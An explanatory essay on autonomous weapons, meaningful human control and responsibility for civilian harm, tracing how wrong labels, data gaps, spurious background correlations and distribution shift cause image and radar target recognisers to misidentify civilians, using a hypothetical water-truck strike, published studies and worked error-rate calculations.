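# Human control and responsibility for harms from data faults in autonomous weapons

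## Autonomous weapons, human control and kinds of responsibility

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human action. Some recognise targets with machine learning, which means that their software derived its rules from examples instead of being given them by a programmer. A data fault is any defect in those examples, in stored target data or in incoming sensor data, or any mismatch between them, that can make the weapon misidentify a target. The weapon can then attack people or objects that no one meant to attack, and it may be hard to say who should be held responsible.

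In a hypothetical case, an army launches a loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until its software finds a target and then dives into it. The commander has restricted it to military trucks on one stretch of supply road behind the enemy front, for two hours. Reports from that morning show only military traffic there. In the second hour, a civilian truck carrying drinking water to a village turns on to the road. The software compares the camera image with what it learned from pictures of military trucks and gives it a score of 0.94 out of 1. The army requires 0.90, so the munition dives. The driver dies and the village loses its water. The commander never saw the truck, the engineers had tested the software and found it good, the people who labelled the training pictures had never heard of the road, and none of them intended the harm.

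### What makes a weapon autonomous

Governments in the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), a forum under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, have argued for years over how to define an autonomous weapon. The group's draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts as autonomous if a human has set the parameters of its targets. In September 2026 the group's chair explained how to tell whether a weapon is autonomous, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Attackers who send a weapon against a particular formation they have picked out have chosen a specific group of targets. If they specify only a class and the weapon selects which objects in that class to attack,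 the weapon is still autonomous. The water-truck munition is autonomous by this test, since its commander chose "military trucks" and the munition selected this one.

A remotely operated drone can look just like the munition but, as the Turkish broadcaster A News explains, may leave targeting and the use of force entirely to a human operator. Some products are harder to classify. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Ukrainian modules for "last mile" autonomy, which let a piloted drone finish its attack after jamming has cut the radio link. If the module only follows a vehicle that the pilot has already chosen, a human selected the target. But a drone whose module can find a new target has the capability that the chair described, even if the pilot seldom uses it.

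A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for a human who decides whether to attack, and is not itself an autonomous weapon. Wood and colleagues give the example of Lavender, an Israeli database known mainly from journalists' interviews with intelligence analysts. It scores people on patterns such as phone contacts and frequent changes of residence, and flags the highest scorers for possible attack. An image recogniser could be used in either a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon. If the same software had shown the water truck to an analyst as a probable military truck, she would have had at least a chance to notice the mistake, which nobody had with the munition.

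Humans do much of the target selection in an autonomous attack. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, explains that people decide which category of object is a lawful target, build the profile that the weapon will match against, and set the level of confidence that a match must reach. The weapon then determines whether the object its sensor detects belongs to that category. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, does this by comparing radar emissions with a stored library of air-defence signatures, which does not require machine learning. The SPICE-250, also Israeli, has a recognition mode that learns the characteristics of target types before the strike, so it uses visible features as a proxy for the facts that make an object a lawful target. Sari illustrates the risk with a rocket launcher and an ice-cream van.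 Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish which of the two the sensor has detected.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), asks states to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. To illustrate the danger, it describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and returns to civilian use before the strike. The use of the bus changed, whereas the water truck was always civilian and the software misclassified it. That error could also happen under the narrower rule, but probably less often, because fewer civilian vehicles resemble a tank than resemble an army truck.

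### How engineers build a target recogniser

Engineers first collect pictures from drones, satellites, test ranges and the internet, or generate them by computer. People then label each picture with the answer the software should learn to give, such as "military truck", "civilian truck" or "no vehicle". They often draw a box round the object as well.

The recogniser is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in the brightness and colour of every point in a picture and produces a score for each label. At the start the scores are close to worthless. A training program compares each score with the label, measures the error, and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce it, repeating this many times through the whole collection. It looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average of L(f(x; θ), y) over all the training pairs, where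 x is a picture, y its label, f the recogniser and L the measure of error. Nobody writes down that army trucks have canvas covers or a certain wheelbase. The parameters can end up encoding any pattern that lowers the average error, and the program has only the labels to measure that error against.

Before training the recogniser, the engineers set aside some of the labelled pictures. After training, they run it on these held-out pictures and count its mistakes, which shows whether it has only memorised its training pictures. But the held-out pictures usually come from the same collection as the rest, so if that collection has no pictures of civilian water trucks, the test won't include any.

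Next someone has to choose the threshold, the score at which the weapon may attack. Suppose the held-out set has 1,000 pictures of military trucks and 1,000 of civilian trucks. With a threshold of 0.90, the recogniser might find 920 of the military trucks and wrongly flag 20 of the civilian ones (false positives); with 0.97, it might find 700 and wrongly flag 4. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more military trucks, so people have to judge before launch how much risk is acceptable. The score is the output of a function fitted to other pictures. Engineers can treat a score of 0.94 as a 94 per cent chance that the truck was military only if they have checked such scores against results in similar conditions.

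Finally, the engineers install the software in the weapon, usually with the software's parameters frozen. Under the GGE on LAWS draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, including by learning during use, without human intervention.

Armies publish little about the data used to train their weapons. One of the few public figures concerns the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose software learned from more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that these frames would make between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of film, and they question whether that is enough for a weapon meant to destroy vehicles and probably kill the people inside. However, they allow that the developers probably chose the frames carefully, and software can learn far more from 800,000 varied frames than from a few hours of continuous film. The frame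 count also does not show how many vehicles, seasons, camera angles and civilian objects that resemble targets the frames cover.

### Meaningful human control

From about 2013, Article 36, a British campaign group, circulated papers that called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Diplomats quickly adopted the phrase, partly because it was vague. Until then, much of the debate had been about when an automatic weapon becomes an autonomous one, and governments were far apart. The British defence ministry used "autonomous" only for machines that could understand a commander's higher intent, which did not exist, while the American definition covered weapons already in service. The idea of human control shifted the discussion to the obligations of people who use force, which diplomats could debate without engineering knowledge. A government that wanted a ban and a government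 that owned autonomous weapons could both endorse the phrase because each could decide what it meant.

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing for delegates, the political scientist Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, managing partner of Article 36, start from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts, without understanding what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantial sense. Roff and Moyes leave everything between those two points to negotiation, and they treat the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the definition is still to come.

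That openness has drawbacks. Turkey was ready to join the 2026 consensus but put on record in the United Nations transcript that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard. Sari complains that an army can learn little from such abstractions about what it must do in a concrete case, although he would still prefer an open concept to a badly drafted definition.

Roff and Moyes also list elements of human control. They call the list neither definitive nor exhaustive, but it yields four conditions that one can check against an actual attack.

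The user must be able to predict how the weapon will behave, which requires reliable and transparent technology but also depends on the surroundings. Roff and Moyes observe that a commander's predictions get worse as the area widens, the time lengthens and the environment grows more complex. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states removed references to predictability and reliability from that year's final text.

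The user must also have accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the context. For the commander in the water-truck case, this meant the morning's traffic reports and whatever the engineers had passed on about the recogniser's errors.

Someone must be able to intervene in time. A human has to start the attack while the information behind it is still accurate, and there has to be a way to stop it. Roff and Moyes are surprisingly permissive about this intervention, which may come from another system or process instead of a person, and they allow "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to days. An automatic abort that triggers when the score drops would seem to qualify, but it would not have protected the water truck, because the truck's score was high.

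Lastly, there must be people whom others can hold to account. Roff and Moyes intend this partly to identify the responsible person afterwards and partly to make people careful beforehand, because they expect to be held to account. But if control requires accountability by definition, it is circular to use control as evidence that somebody is accountable. It is safer to judge how much control people had by prediction, information and intervention, and to treat accountability as the question in dispute.

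### Kinds and conditions of responsibility

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, contains the main rules for judging an attack. The rule of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify their targets and spare civilians.

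These duties fall on states, warring parties and individuals, and the GGE on LAWS draft explicitly states that they do not fall on machines. Nobody can escape them by blaming the munition. But asking who is responsible for the water truck still raises several questions, because a person or a state can be responsible in different ways.

Moral blame is the judgement that someone acted badly and deserves reproach, even if no court is involved and no law was broken. An engineer who suspected that the training pictures lacked civilian trucks, but kept quiet to meet a deadline, would deserve some blame. Criminal guilt requires a court to find that an individual committed a defined crime. War crimes generally require a guilty state of mind, so an honest mistake usually doesn't qualify. Military discipline also covers less serious failings. Roff has compared advanced autonomous weapons to the marine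 mammals that navies use to locate mines, a comparison recounted in her paper with Moyes. The handlers of these animals can be guilty of dereliction of duty if they fail to train or care for them properly.

Civil liability is a duty to compensate. It often rests on negligence, though in some product cases a defect is enough. Some legal systems shield armed forces and their suppliers from such claims. Under state responsibility, a state owes reparation when the conduct of its armed forces breaches an international obligation, even if no soldier is guilty of a crime. A state could therefore owe the village compensation for the truck and the driver's death even though no individual deserved punishment.

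Moral blame has the strictest traditional requirements. They go back at least to Aristotle, who held that people act involuntarily when they act under compulsion or through ignorance. Philosophers now speak of a control condition, that the person had control over the act, and a knowledge condition, that the person knew what they were doing. Both are matters of degree, and a person can be at fault for failing to meet either one. A drunk driver has little control at the moment of the crash, but we blame him for getting into the car. Someone who fires a gun without knowing it is loaded may still be to blame for not checking.

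In the case of the munition, both conditions are divided among several people. The commander controlled the launch, the area and the time but did not pick out the truck, while the engineers controlled the training pictures but had no say over the road. If someone ought to be responsible for the harm but no one meets the conditions, there is a responsibility gap. Some philosophers reply that no one has to meet the conditions alone, since control can be shared among everyone involved, from data collection to launch.

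The knowledge condition is the harder of the two to apply. Everyone involved knew that recognisers make mistakes, and the engineers could have given an error rate for the held-out pictures, but nobody knew that this recogniser would misidentify this truck that afternoon. People who agree on every fact of the case still disagree about whether blame requires this specific knowledge or only the general kind.

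## Faults in the training data: wrong labels, gaps and misleading patterns

A recogniser's error rate is the share of test pictures on which its answer differs from the label. If the labels are wrong, the error rate is wrong too, and a commander who relies on it is misinformed when launching the weapon. The pictures can also leave out whole kinds of vehicle or person, or contain a pattern that predicts the labels but has nothing to do with the target. These faults exist before an army fields the weapon, and a recogniser can get good test results despite all of them.

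### Wrong labels

A label is easy to get right when researchers have parked the tank and photographed it themselves. But a labeller working through drone or satellite footage has only the picture, and some pictures are very hard to read. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds images of the ground from radar echoes, by day or night and in any weather, but the images can be noisy, coarse and geometrically distorted. According to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), only a trained and experienced eye can pick out the subtle differences between such images of targets. The paper suggests giving radar analysts an AI assistant that could, among other jobs, label images automatically. That would save the experts' time, but a recogniser trained on the assistant's labels would learn its mistakes. If the assistant had also labelled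 the test images, the test would count those mistakes as correct answers.

Even experts also have to guess when a label depends on something the picture doesn't show. A good analyst may be able to name the model of a truck, but an army and a haulage firm can own the same model. Labelling such a truck "military" is then a guess about who owns it or what it is carrying. An analyst who knows that the footage came from an army depot will guess better than one who doesn't, but the training file may record both guesses in the same way, with no sign of doubt.

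Labelling people is harder still. A uniform usually marks a combatant in a war between states, but fighters in a civil war may wear none, and whether someone is a lawful target then depends mostly on what that person does. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains that developers use proxies, which are signs that stand in for a fact they cannot measure directly. Raised arms might stand in for surrender. When developers choose proxies for people the weapon may attack, they draw on their own assumptions about how enemies look and behave. Laura Bruun and Marta Bo, two SIPRI researchers, wrote in a 2025 post on an ICRC blog that a system might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of the enemy in a place where migrant workers use them, or take armed men for fighters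 when they are hunting or celebrating. *Bytes and Battles* (2024), written by Yasmin Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, adds that carrying a weapon may be a fair sign of a combatant in one region and a civilian custom in another, so a labeller who marks a rifle correctly may still mislabel the person carrying it.

Afina and Grand-Clément list accidental mislabelling and deliberate poisoning by an adversary among the problems of military data, but they do not estimate how common mislabelling is. A hypothetical figure is enough to show why testing can miss mislabelling.

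Suppose that 5 per cent of the pictures labelled "military truck", in both the training set and the test set, show civilian trucks. If the test set has 1,000 pictures with that label, 50 of them are wrongly labelled. A recogniser that has learned to reproduce the labels scores 100 per cent on these pictures, although it mistakes 50 civilian trucks for military ones. A recogniser that identified every truck correctly would score 95 per cent, because its answers would differ from 50 of the labels. An engineer who chose between the two by their test scores would pick the worse one.

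This happens only if the labelling mistakes follow a pattern. If tired labellers had mislabelled a few civilian trucks at random, the recogniser could not work out from the pictures which ones they had got wrong. It would see many more trucks of the same appearance with the correct label, and would mostly learn that label. Its score on the pictures labelled "military truck" would drop to about 95 per cent, which might prompt somebody to check the labels. But if the labellers took every truck with a canvas cover for an army truck, the recogniser could learn the same rule. The test would then count its mistakes as correct, so they would not lower its score.

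The error rate might not stay at 5 per cent in use. A recogniser that had learned to identify army trucks by their canvas covers would flag nearly every canvas-covered civilian truck, and on a road where these outnumbered army trucks, most of its attacks would hit civilians. Raising the threshold would not help much, because training would have raised the scores of these civilian trucks along with those of army trucks. The commander could ask for the test results, read them carefully and set limits based on them, and still be unable to predict what the weapon would do.

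### Gaps, secrecy and synthetic images

A correctly labelled collection can still lack some objects. Military collections are likely to have such gaps, according to Afina and Grand-Clément, because military data are scarcer and harder to obtain than civilian data. Different services, allied governments and contractors hold parts of the data, process them to different standards and may be unable or unwilling to share them. Secrecy rules restrict access further, and some armed forces have trouble digitising records of past operations. Enemy equipment is an obvious gap. An army can photograph its own trucks from every side and in every season, but it may have only a few poor satellite images of a new enemy vehicle.

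Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how much accuracy can fall when views are missing from the training data. The preprint uses ATRNet-STAR, a public collection of radar images that covers 40 types of civilian vehicle at four depression angles (how steeply the radar looks down). Shaya trained a recogniser on 230 images of each type and changed only the angles from which those images came. After training on a single angle, the recogniser named 83 to 89 per cent of vehicles correctly at that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees.

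Adding more angles did not help, because the total number of images was fixed and each new angle left fewer images for the others. Even a collection as large as the Cheongeom missile's 800,000 frames may contain few images of some important views.

Another of Shaya's results is more worrying for weapons. Shaya gave the recogniser training images at the test angle for most types of vehicle but withheld them for a few. With a gap of 45 degrees, it named the missing types correctly only 9.0 per cent of the time, compared with 22.4 per cent when no type had images at that angle. It assigned most of the missing types' images to types it did have. It had probably learned to associate the general look of that angle with the types it had seen there. An army could produce the same effect by collecting pictures of military trucks from high above and of civilian trucks only from the roadside. A weapon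 could then mistake a civilian truck seen from above for a military target. Shaya's recogniser had to pick one of its 40 types, whereas a weapon can hold fire when the score is low, but a vehicle missing from the data does not always get a low score.

Engineers often try to fill gaps with synthetic images. They can build a three-dimensional model of an enemy tank from a handful of photographs and render it from any angle, in any light, with automatically correct labels. Afina and Grand-Clément acknowledge that this broadens the supply of training data but warn that synthetic data may not reproduce the real world well enough and can even make a system perform worse. The rendered tank has only the features its designers knew about or thought of adding. If they leave out mud, cut branches and improvised armour, the recogniser is never trained on a tank that has them. Synthetic images can also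 introduce a false clue. If all the tanks in a collection are computer-generated and all the civilian trucks are real, a recogniser can score well by learning to detect computer graphics.

### What "bias" means and where it comes from

Discussions of people and places missing from training data usually use the word "bias", which has no agreed meaning. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI background paper (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024), describes a neutral meaning and a value-laden one. In the neutral sense, bias is any skew in how a system performs. A self-driving car trained on data from London will drive better in London, and nobody need object to that. SIPRI's 2025 report gives the example of a weapon programmed to attack one type of enemy tank, a bias its users want. In the value-laden sense, bias is always bad because it means a system treats some groups of people unfairly.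 People who want reliable systems tend to prefer the neutral meaning, while the value-laden meaning comes largely from concern about discrimination in fields such as health care and policing.

Diplomats have also debated whether bias can be wanted or intended. Blanchard and Bruun observe that the governments that raise the subject still share a worry about unfairness, and they advise basing a definition on it. SIPRI's 2025 report does so, defining bias as an unintended, systemic and unfair inclination towards or against certain people.

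That definition suits the governments' concern, but it does not cover every dangerous gap. The driver of the water truck died because the recogniser confused his vehicle with an army truck, and that confusion need not have involved his ethnicity, sex or age. An army that checked its data only for unfairness between social groups could miss that it had no pictures of water trucks.

Blanchard and Bruun trace bias to society, to data processing and algorithm development, and to how the system is used. Social inequalities affect who appears in the data and how often. Developers might, for example, treat Western church architecture as typical of all civilian buildings, or the male body as typical of all bodies when assessing a weapon's effects on people. SIPRI's later report adds that, because of skewed media coverage, the internet has more pictures of dark-skinned terrorists than of white ones,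 so a system trained on those pictures could be more likely to identify black people as threats.

An accurate data set can still have this problem. Blanchard and Bruun imagine one that correctly records where an army has targeted terrorist cells. If the army watched some districts much more closely than others, it will have found and attacked more cells there, and the record will reflect where the army looked as well as where the cells were. More data of the same kind would only strengthen the pattern. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), a briefing by a campaign group, similarly objects to the assumption that feeding a weapon more personal data will make it more accurate.

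Developers' choices, including their labels, proxies and measures of success, introduce bias during data processing and algorithm development. Bias in use arises when people deploy a system somewhere its designers did not expect, for example when they use a threat detector in a city after training it in the countryside. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the system receives in use.

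Bias can lead a weapon to mistake a civilian for a target, or lead software to miss a civilian. SIPRI gives the examples of a system that fails to detect people in wheelchairs because its training data included none, and of software that estimates civilian presence from phone activity and overlooks people without phones. A weapon could then identify a tank correctly and still kill undetected civilians beside it. Privacy International claims that even the most advanced militaries struggle to distinguish a walking cane from a gun, but it relies on a legal analysis of the rights of people with disabilities and gives no error rate.

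Much of the evidence on military bias consists of plausible examples that do not show how often the errors occur. Blanchard and Bruun's study for SIPRI drew on published literature, five expert interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical attacks, and they call the military consequences of bias relatively underexplored. The evidence on vehicles and their backgrounds is much better, because researchers can run experiments on public images.

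### Patterns that have nothing to do with the target

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but does not reliably predict it elsewhere. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 pictures of military trucks show dirt tracks, and 900 out of 1,000 pictures of civilian trucks show tarmac. A rule that classifies trucks on dirt tracks as military and trucks on tarmac as civilian gives the right answer for 1,800 of the 2,000 pictures using only the road surface.

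Training favours such a rule because the picture includes the ground as well as the truck, and the training formula doesn't specify that the truck is what matters. If the trucks look similar but dirt is easy to tell from tarmac, using the ground may be the quickest way to reduce the error. The recogniser may later learn about cabs and wheels too, but the dirt can still add to the score. In a farming district with no paved roads, the dirt would then bring every civilian truck closer to the attack threshold, regardless of the truck's own features.

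The best-known example of a misleading pattern in training data is probably a legend. In AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 version, the US Army wanted a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it classified another 100 photographs without a mistake. The Pentagon then found that it did no better than chance. The network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because all the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days.

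*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, collects many other versions, going back to 1992, that contradict one another. Some have American and Russian tanks, and one has real tanks and plywood ones. In one version the clue is the angle of the shadows, and in another, told by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, it is how two rolls of film were developed. The essay traces the story to a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s about some early research, whose designers had built their data set to avoid the problem. *Detecting Tanks*, a blog post, also concludes that the story is probably invented. Even the early sources call it a legend or possibly apocryphal, and none of the many people who would have worked on such a project has come forward. A later update to the post names a 1964 paper by Kanal and Randall as a possible origin.

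A similar story, about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the pictures, does come from a real experiment, but according to the essay, the researchers trained the network badly on purpose to see whether people would notice.

Researchers have documented a misleading pattern in radar images for more than 20 years. The images come from MSTAR, a public dataset of ten military vehicles, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers and a truck, which American defence agencies released in the 1990s. Recognition software now scores about 99 per cent on its standard test. Schumacher and colleagues warned in 2004 and 2005 that several methods owed their high scores to the ground around the vehicles, which radar engineers call clutter.

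Shaya repeated this check with a modern network. Each MSTAR image was 128 pixels square with the vehicle in the middle. Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels, leaving a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground, then trained and tested the network on that frame. It identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Shaya did the same with ATRNet-STAR, and also ran the opposite test, in which the network was given only a square around the vehicle. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three training runs.

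| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1 | 90.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle and nearby ground only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 30.8 |
| Random guessing | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The background-only result proves that the ground contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles. Because Shaya trained a separate network for each kind of input, it leaves open whether a network relies on the ground when it can also see the vehicle. Other experiments come closer to showing that it does. In one that Shaya recounts, researchers removed the clutter from the images they gave to a network trained in the ordinary way, and its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 per cent, almost as low as the 27 per cent it scored when they hid the vehicle instead. Part of the fall may have come from the unfamiliar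 look of an image with a blank background.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured the contribution of each part of the image. They divided MSTAR images into the target (T), its radar shadow (H) and the clutter (C), and used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work fairly. If v is the network's score for the correct vehicle when only certain regions are visible, the contribution of the clutter is

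φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,H) − v(H)] + ⅓[v(C,T,H) − v(T,H)].

The contribution of ground clutter is the average amount it adds to the score, over every order in which the three regions could be revealed. Across eight networks, clutter accounted for between 27 and 50 per cent of the total contribution. The network with the largest share, just under 50 per cent, also had the highest test accuracy, at 98.2 per cent, so choosing a recogniser by test accuracy would have selected the one that depended most on clutter.

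Li and colleagues also explain how the networks could identify a vehicle from its background. All the MSTAR scenes are flat grassland, but the height, density and moisture of the vegetation affect how it reflects radar, and the backgrounds differed between types of vehicle. The brightness of each type of vehicle relative to its background was therefore similar in the training and test images. When they adjusted the images to remove that clue, the networks relied less on the background, but the larger networks could still use its texture.

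Newer data and a larger model did not solve the problem. ATRNet-STAR covers several scenes, and its creators criticised MSTAR for its single grass field, yet a network shown only the background still scored 63.3 per cent. The standard ATRNet-STAR test probably inflates every method's score, because it divides the images at random and nearly identical views of one vehicle can end up in both the training and test sets. Shaya also tried SARATR-X, a model already trained on about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle removed, it scored 4 to 6 percentage points higher than the first network on both collections, although the two scored almost the same on whole images. If anything, the extra radar training made the model better at using the ground to identify vehicles. Shaya tested only one such model with one training method, so others might behave differently.

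For the new scenes, Shaya trained the network on images from sandstone and bare soil and tested it on images from a factory, a city and woodland. Accuracy on whole images fell from 96.8 per cent in the training scenes to 22.8 per cent in the new ones. Hiding most of the background raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8 per cent, so the background was now misleading the network, but this recovered only 8 of the 74 percentage points lost. The true effect of the background may be larger, because the visible square was 80 pixels wide and the median vehicle took up only about 45, which left plenty of ground in view.

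## When the battlefield differs from the data

A recogniser can learn a type of vehicle in one place and fail to recognise it in another. In Shaya's scene-change test, the training data included all 40 types of vehicle, yet the network correctly named only 23.9 per cent of vehicles at the factory, 22.2 per cent in the city and 20.0 per cent in the woodland. Other researchers' networks did no better overall, with published scores between 12.9 and 33.6 per cent on the same test. Misleading backgrounds account for some of these errors, but apparently not most.

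### Error in testing and error in use

A distribution describes how often each combination of picture and correct answer occurs. Let P(x, y) be the distribution behind the training and test pictures, where x is a picture and y is what it really shows, and let Q(x, y) be the distribution that the weapon meets in use. There is distribution shift whenever P and Q differ. A recogniser f then has two error rates:

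R_P(f) = probability that f(x) ≠ y when (x, y) is drawn from P

R_Q(f) = probability that f(x) ≠ y when (x, y) is drawn from Q

Held-out pictures are used to estimate R_P, but the people on the road are exposed to R_Q. Developers often make a "closed-world assumption" that training, testing and use all draw on one distribution (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*). If so, the two error rates are equal. Otherwise, a low R_P guarantees nothing about R_Q unless someone knows how far apart P and Q are.

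Suppose a recogniser makes mistakes on 2 per cent of its held-out pictures. In use, 70 per cent of its inputs resemble those pictures, and the other 30 per cent show vehicles in snow, which the collection lacks. The error rate in snow could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.4 to 31.4 per cent. In general, R_P and R_Q can differ by no more than the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. That distance is 0.3 in this example, but nobody can measure it for a real battle in advance.

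Engineers try to contain the problem by specifying the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, such as the heaviest rain or the types of road. Hodge and colleagues at the University of York call these conditions the operational design domain. In their example, a car built for Europe isn't expected to read a Chinese road sign, because the sign is outside its domain. But the car may also fail to read a rare European sign, which is inside the domain, if its software was trained on too few pictures of that sign. Similarly, a commander could keep a weapon within its approved conditions and it could still fail to recognize a rare vehicle.

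### Changed inputs and changed meanings

The distribution P(x, y) equals both P(x)P(y|x), the frequency of each picture times the chance of each answer given that picture, and P(y)P(x|y), the frequency of each answer times the chance of each picture given that answer. The kinds of distribution shift differ in which of these factors changes.

In a covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. The weapon receives unfamiliar images, but the correct answer for any given image does not change. Fog, snow, leafless trees, night and new camouflage can all cause this. Hodge and colleagues add the example of a system whose owners move it to a new country with different vehicles, weather and road layouts.

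More training pictures help with some covariate shifts. A recogniser trained only on summer pictures can improve if engineers add winter ones. Thick fog is harder because it removes information as well as changing how the scene looks. If the fog hides everything that distinguishes a water truck from an army truck, no training can restore that information, and the recogniser can at best give a low score.

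In a concept shift, P(x) stays the same but P(y|x) changes, so the same appearance calls for a different label. Suppose only fighters drive white pickups on a certain road for months, because civilians have fled. Analysts correctly label the pickups as military. Then the fighters withdraw and families come home in pickups of the same model. The pictures look the same, but the correct label is now "civilian".

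Training the recogniser on more of the old pictures would only increase its confidence in the wrong answer. Software that checks for unfamiliar pictures would find none. Somebody has to learn from people on the ground or from other intelligence that the fighters have left. A stored target record can go out of date in much the same way. Air Force Times reports that this may have happened before the missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

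Concept shift becomes more likely the longer a war lasts. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, point out that armies change their uniforms and legal definitions can change, so a system becomes less accurate without retraining. They give no measurements. RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, written for the US Air Force, reports that distribution shift can significantly shorten the useful life of AI systems, but that study concerned cybersecurity data, not pictures of vehicles.

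### Why rare targets produce false alarms

In a label shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. Military and civilian vehicles look as they did in the test, but the proportion of each has changed. The recogniser is as good as ever at telling them apart, but a weapon that was nearly always right about the vehicles it selected as targets can now be wrong about half of them.

A recogniser might find 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flag 2 per cent of civilian ones. If engineers test it on 500 vehicles of each kind, it raises 475 true alarms and 10 false ones, so about 98 per cent of its alarms are right. If the army then uses it in a town with 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them military, it flags 19 of the military vehicles and about 20 of the 980 civilian ones, so slightly more than half of its alarms are false.

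If π is the share of vehicles that are military, s the share of those that the recogniser finds and f its false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are right:

πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]

The following figures use the same recogniser throughout, with s = 0.95 and f = 0.02.

| Military vehicles among 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
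| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| 160 | 152 | 17 | 90% |
| 20 | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 5% |

For 90 per cent of alarms to be right again in the town with 20 military vehicles, the engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent without missing any more targets. Raising the threshold would help less. A stricter threshold that found 70 per cent of military vehicles and flagged 0.4 per cent of civilian ones would produce 14 true alarms and about 4 false ones, so 78 per cent of the alarms would be right.

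The scores also become misleading. Suppose the engineers have checked that, in the balanced test, 94 per cent of vehicles with a score of 0.94 were military. Those are odds of 94 to 6. The test had equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, but in the town civilian vehicles outnumber military ones 49 to 1, which divides the odds by 49. The chance that a vehicle with a score of 0.94 is military is then about 24 per cent.

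A commander can use the same arithmetic to reduce the danger. On a road where 95 of every 100 vehicles are military, 99.9 per cent of this recogniser's alarms would be correct. The commander in the water-truck case relied on similar reasoning when he chose a supply road that had carried only military traffic that morning. Most of the protection came from the traffic reports, and it weakened as soon as civilians began to use the road.

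The calculation assumes that civilian vehicles in the town look like those in the test. If the town has many canvas-covered farm trucks and the test had few, the false-positive rate rises too. Real battlefields are likely to combine several kinds of shift, and then neither s nor f can be taken from the test.

### Missing, damaged and deceptive sensor data

Sometimes the scene is familiar but the sensor records it poorly. Hodge and colleagues mention cameras that produce blurred images, mountings that wear out and vibrate, and software that reads a Fahrenheit temperature as Celsius. For radar, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, lists grainy noise, partly hidden targets and electronic jamming among the conditions in which a recogniser should stay reliable.

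Data can also be sharp but incomplete. A wall might hide the water truck's tank and leave visible only the cab, which is a model the army also uses. A careful person would want to see the rest before deciding. The recogniser returns a score anyway, and unless engineers have trained it on partly hidden civilian trucks, that score may be as high as for a fully visible army truck.

Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an October 2020 sales presentation in which an executive of a military sensor company claimed that the firm's algorithm could distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the same video, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. One demonstration does not show how often the software made such errors, but the company had presumably picked footage that it thought would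 impress buyers.

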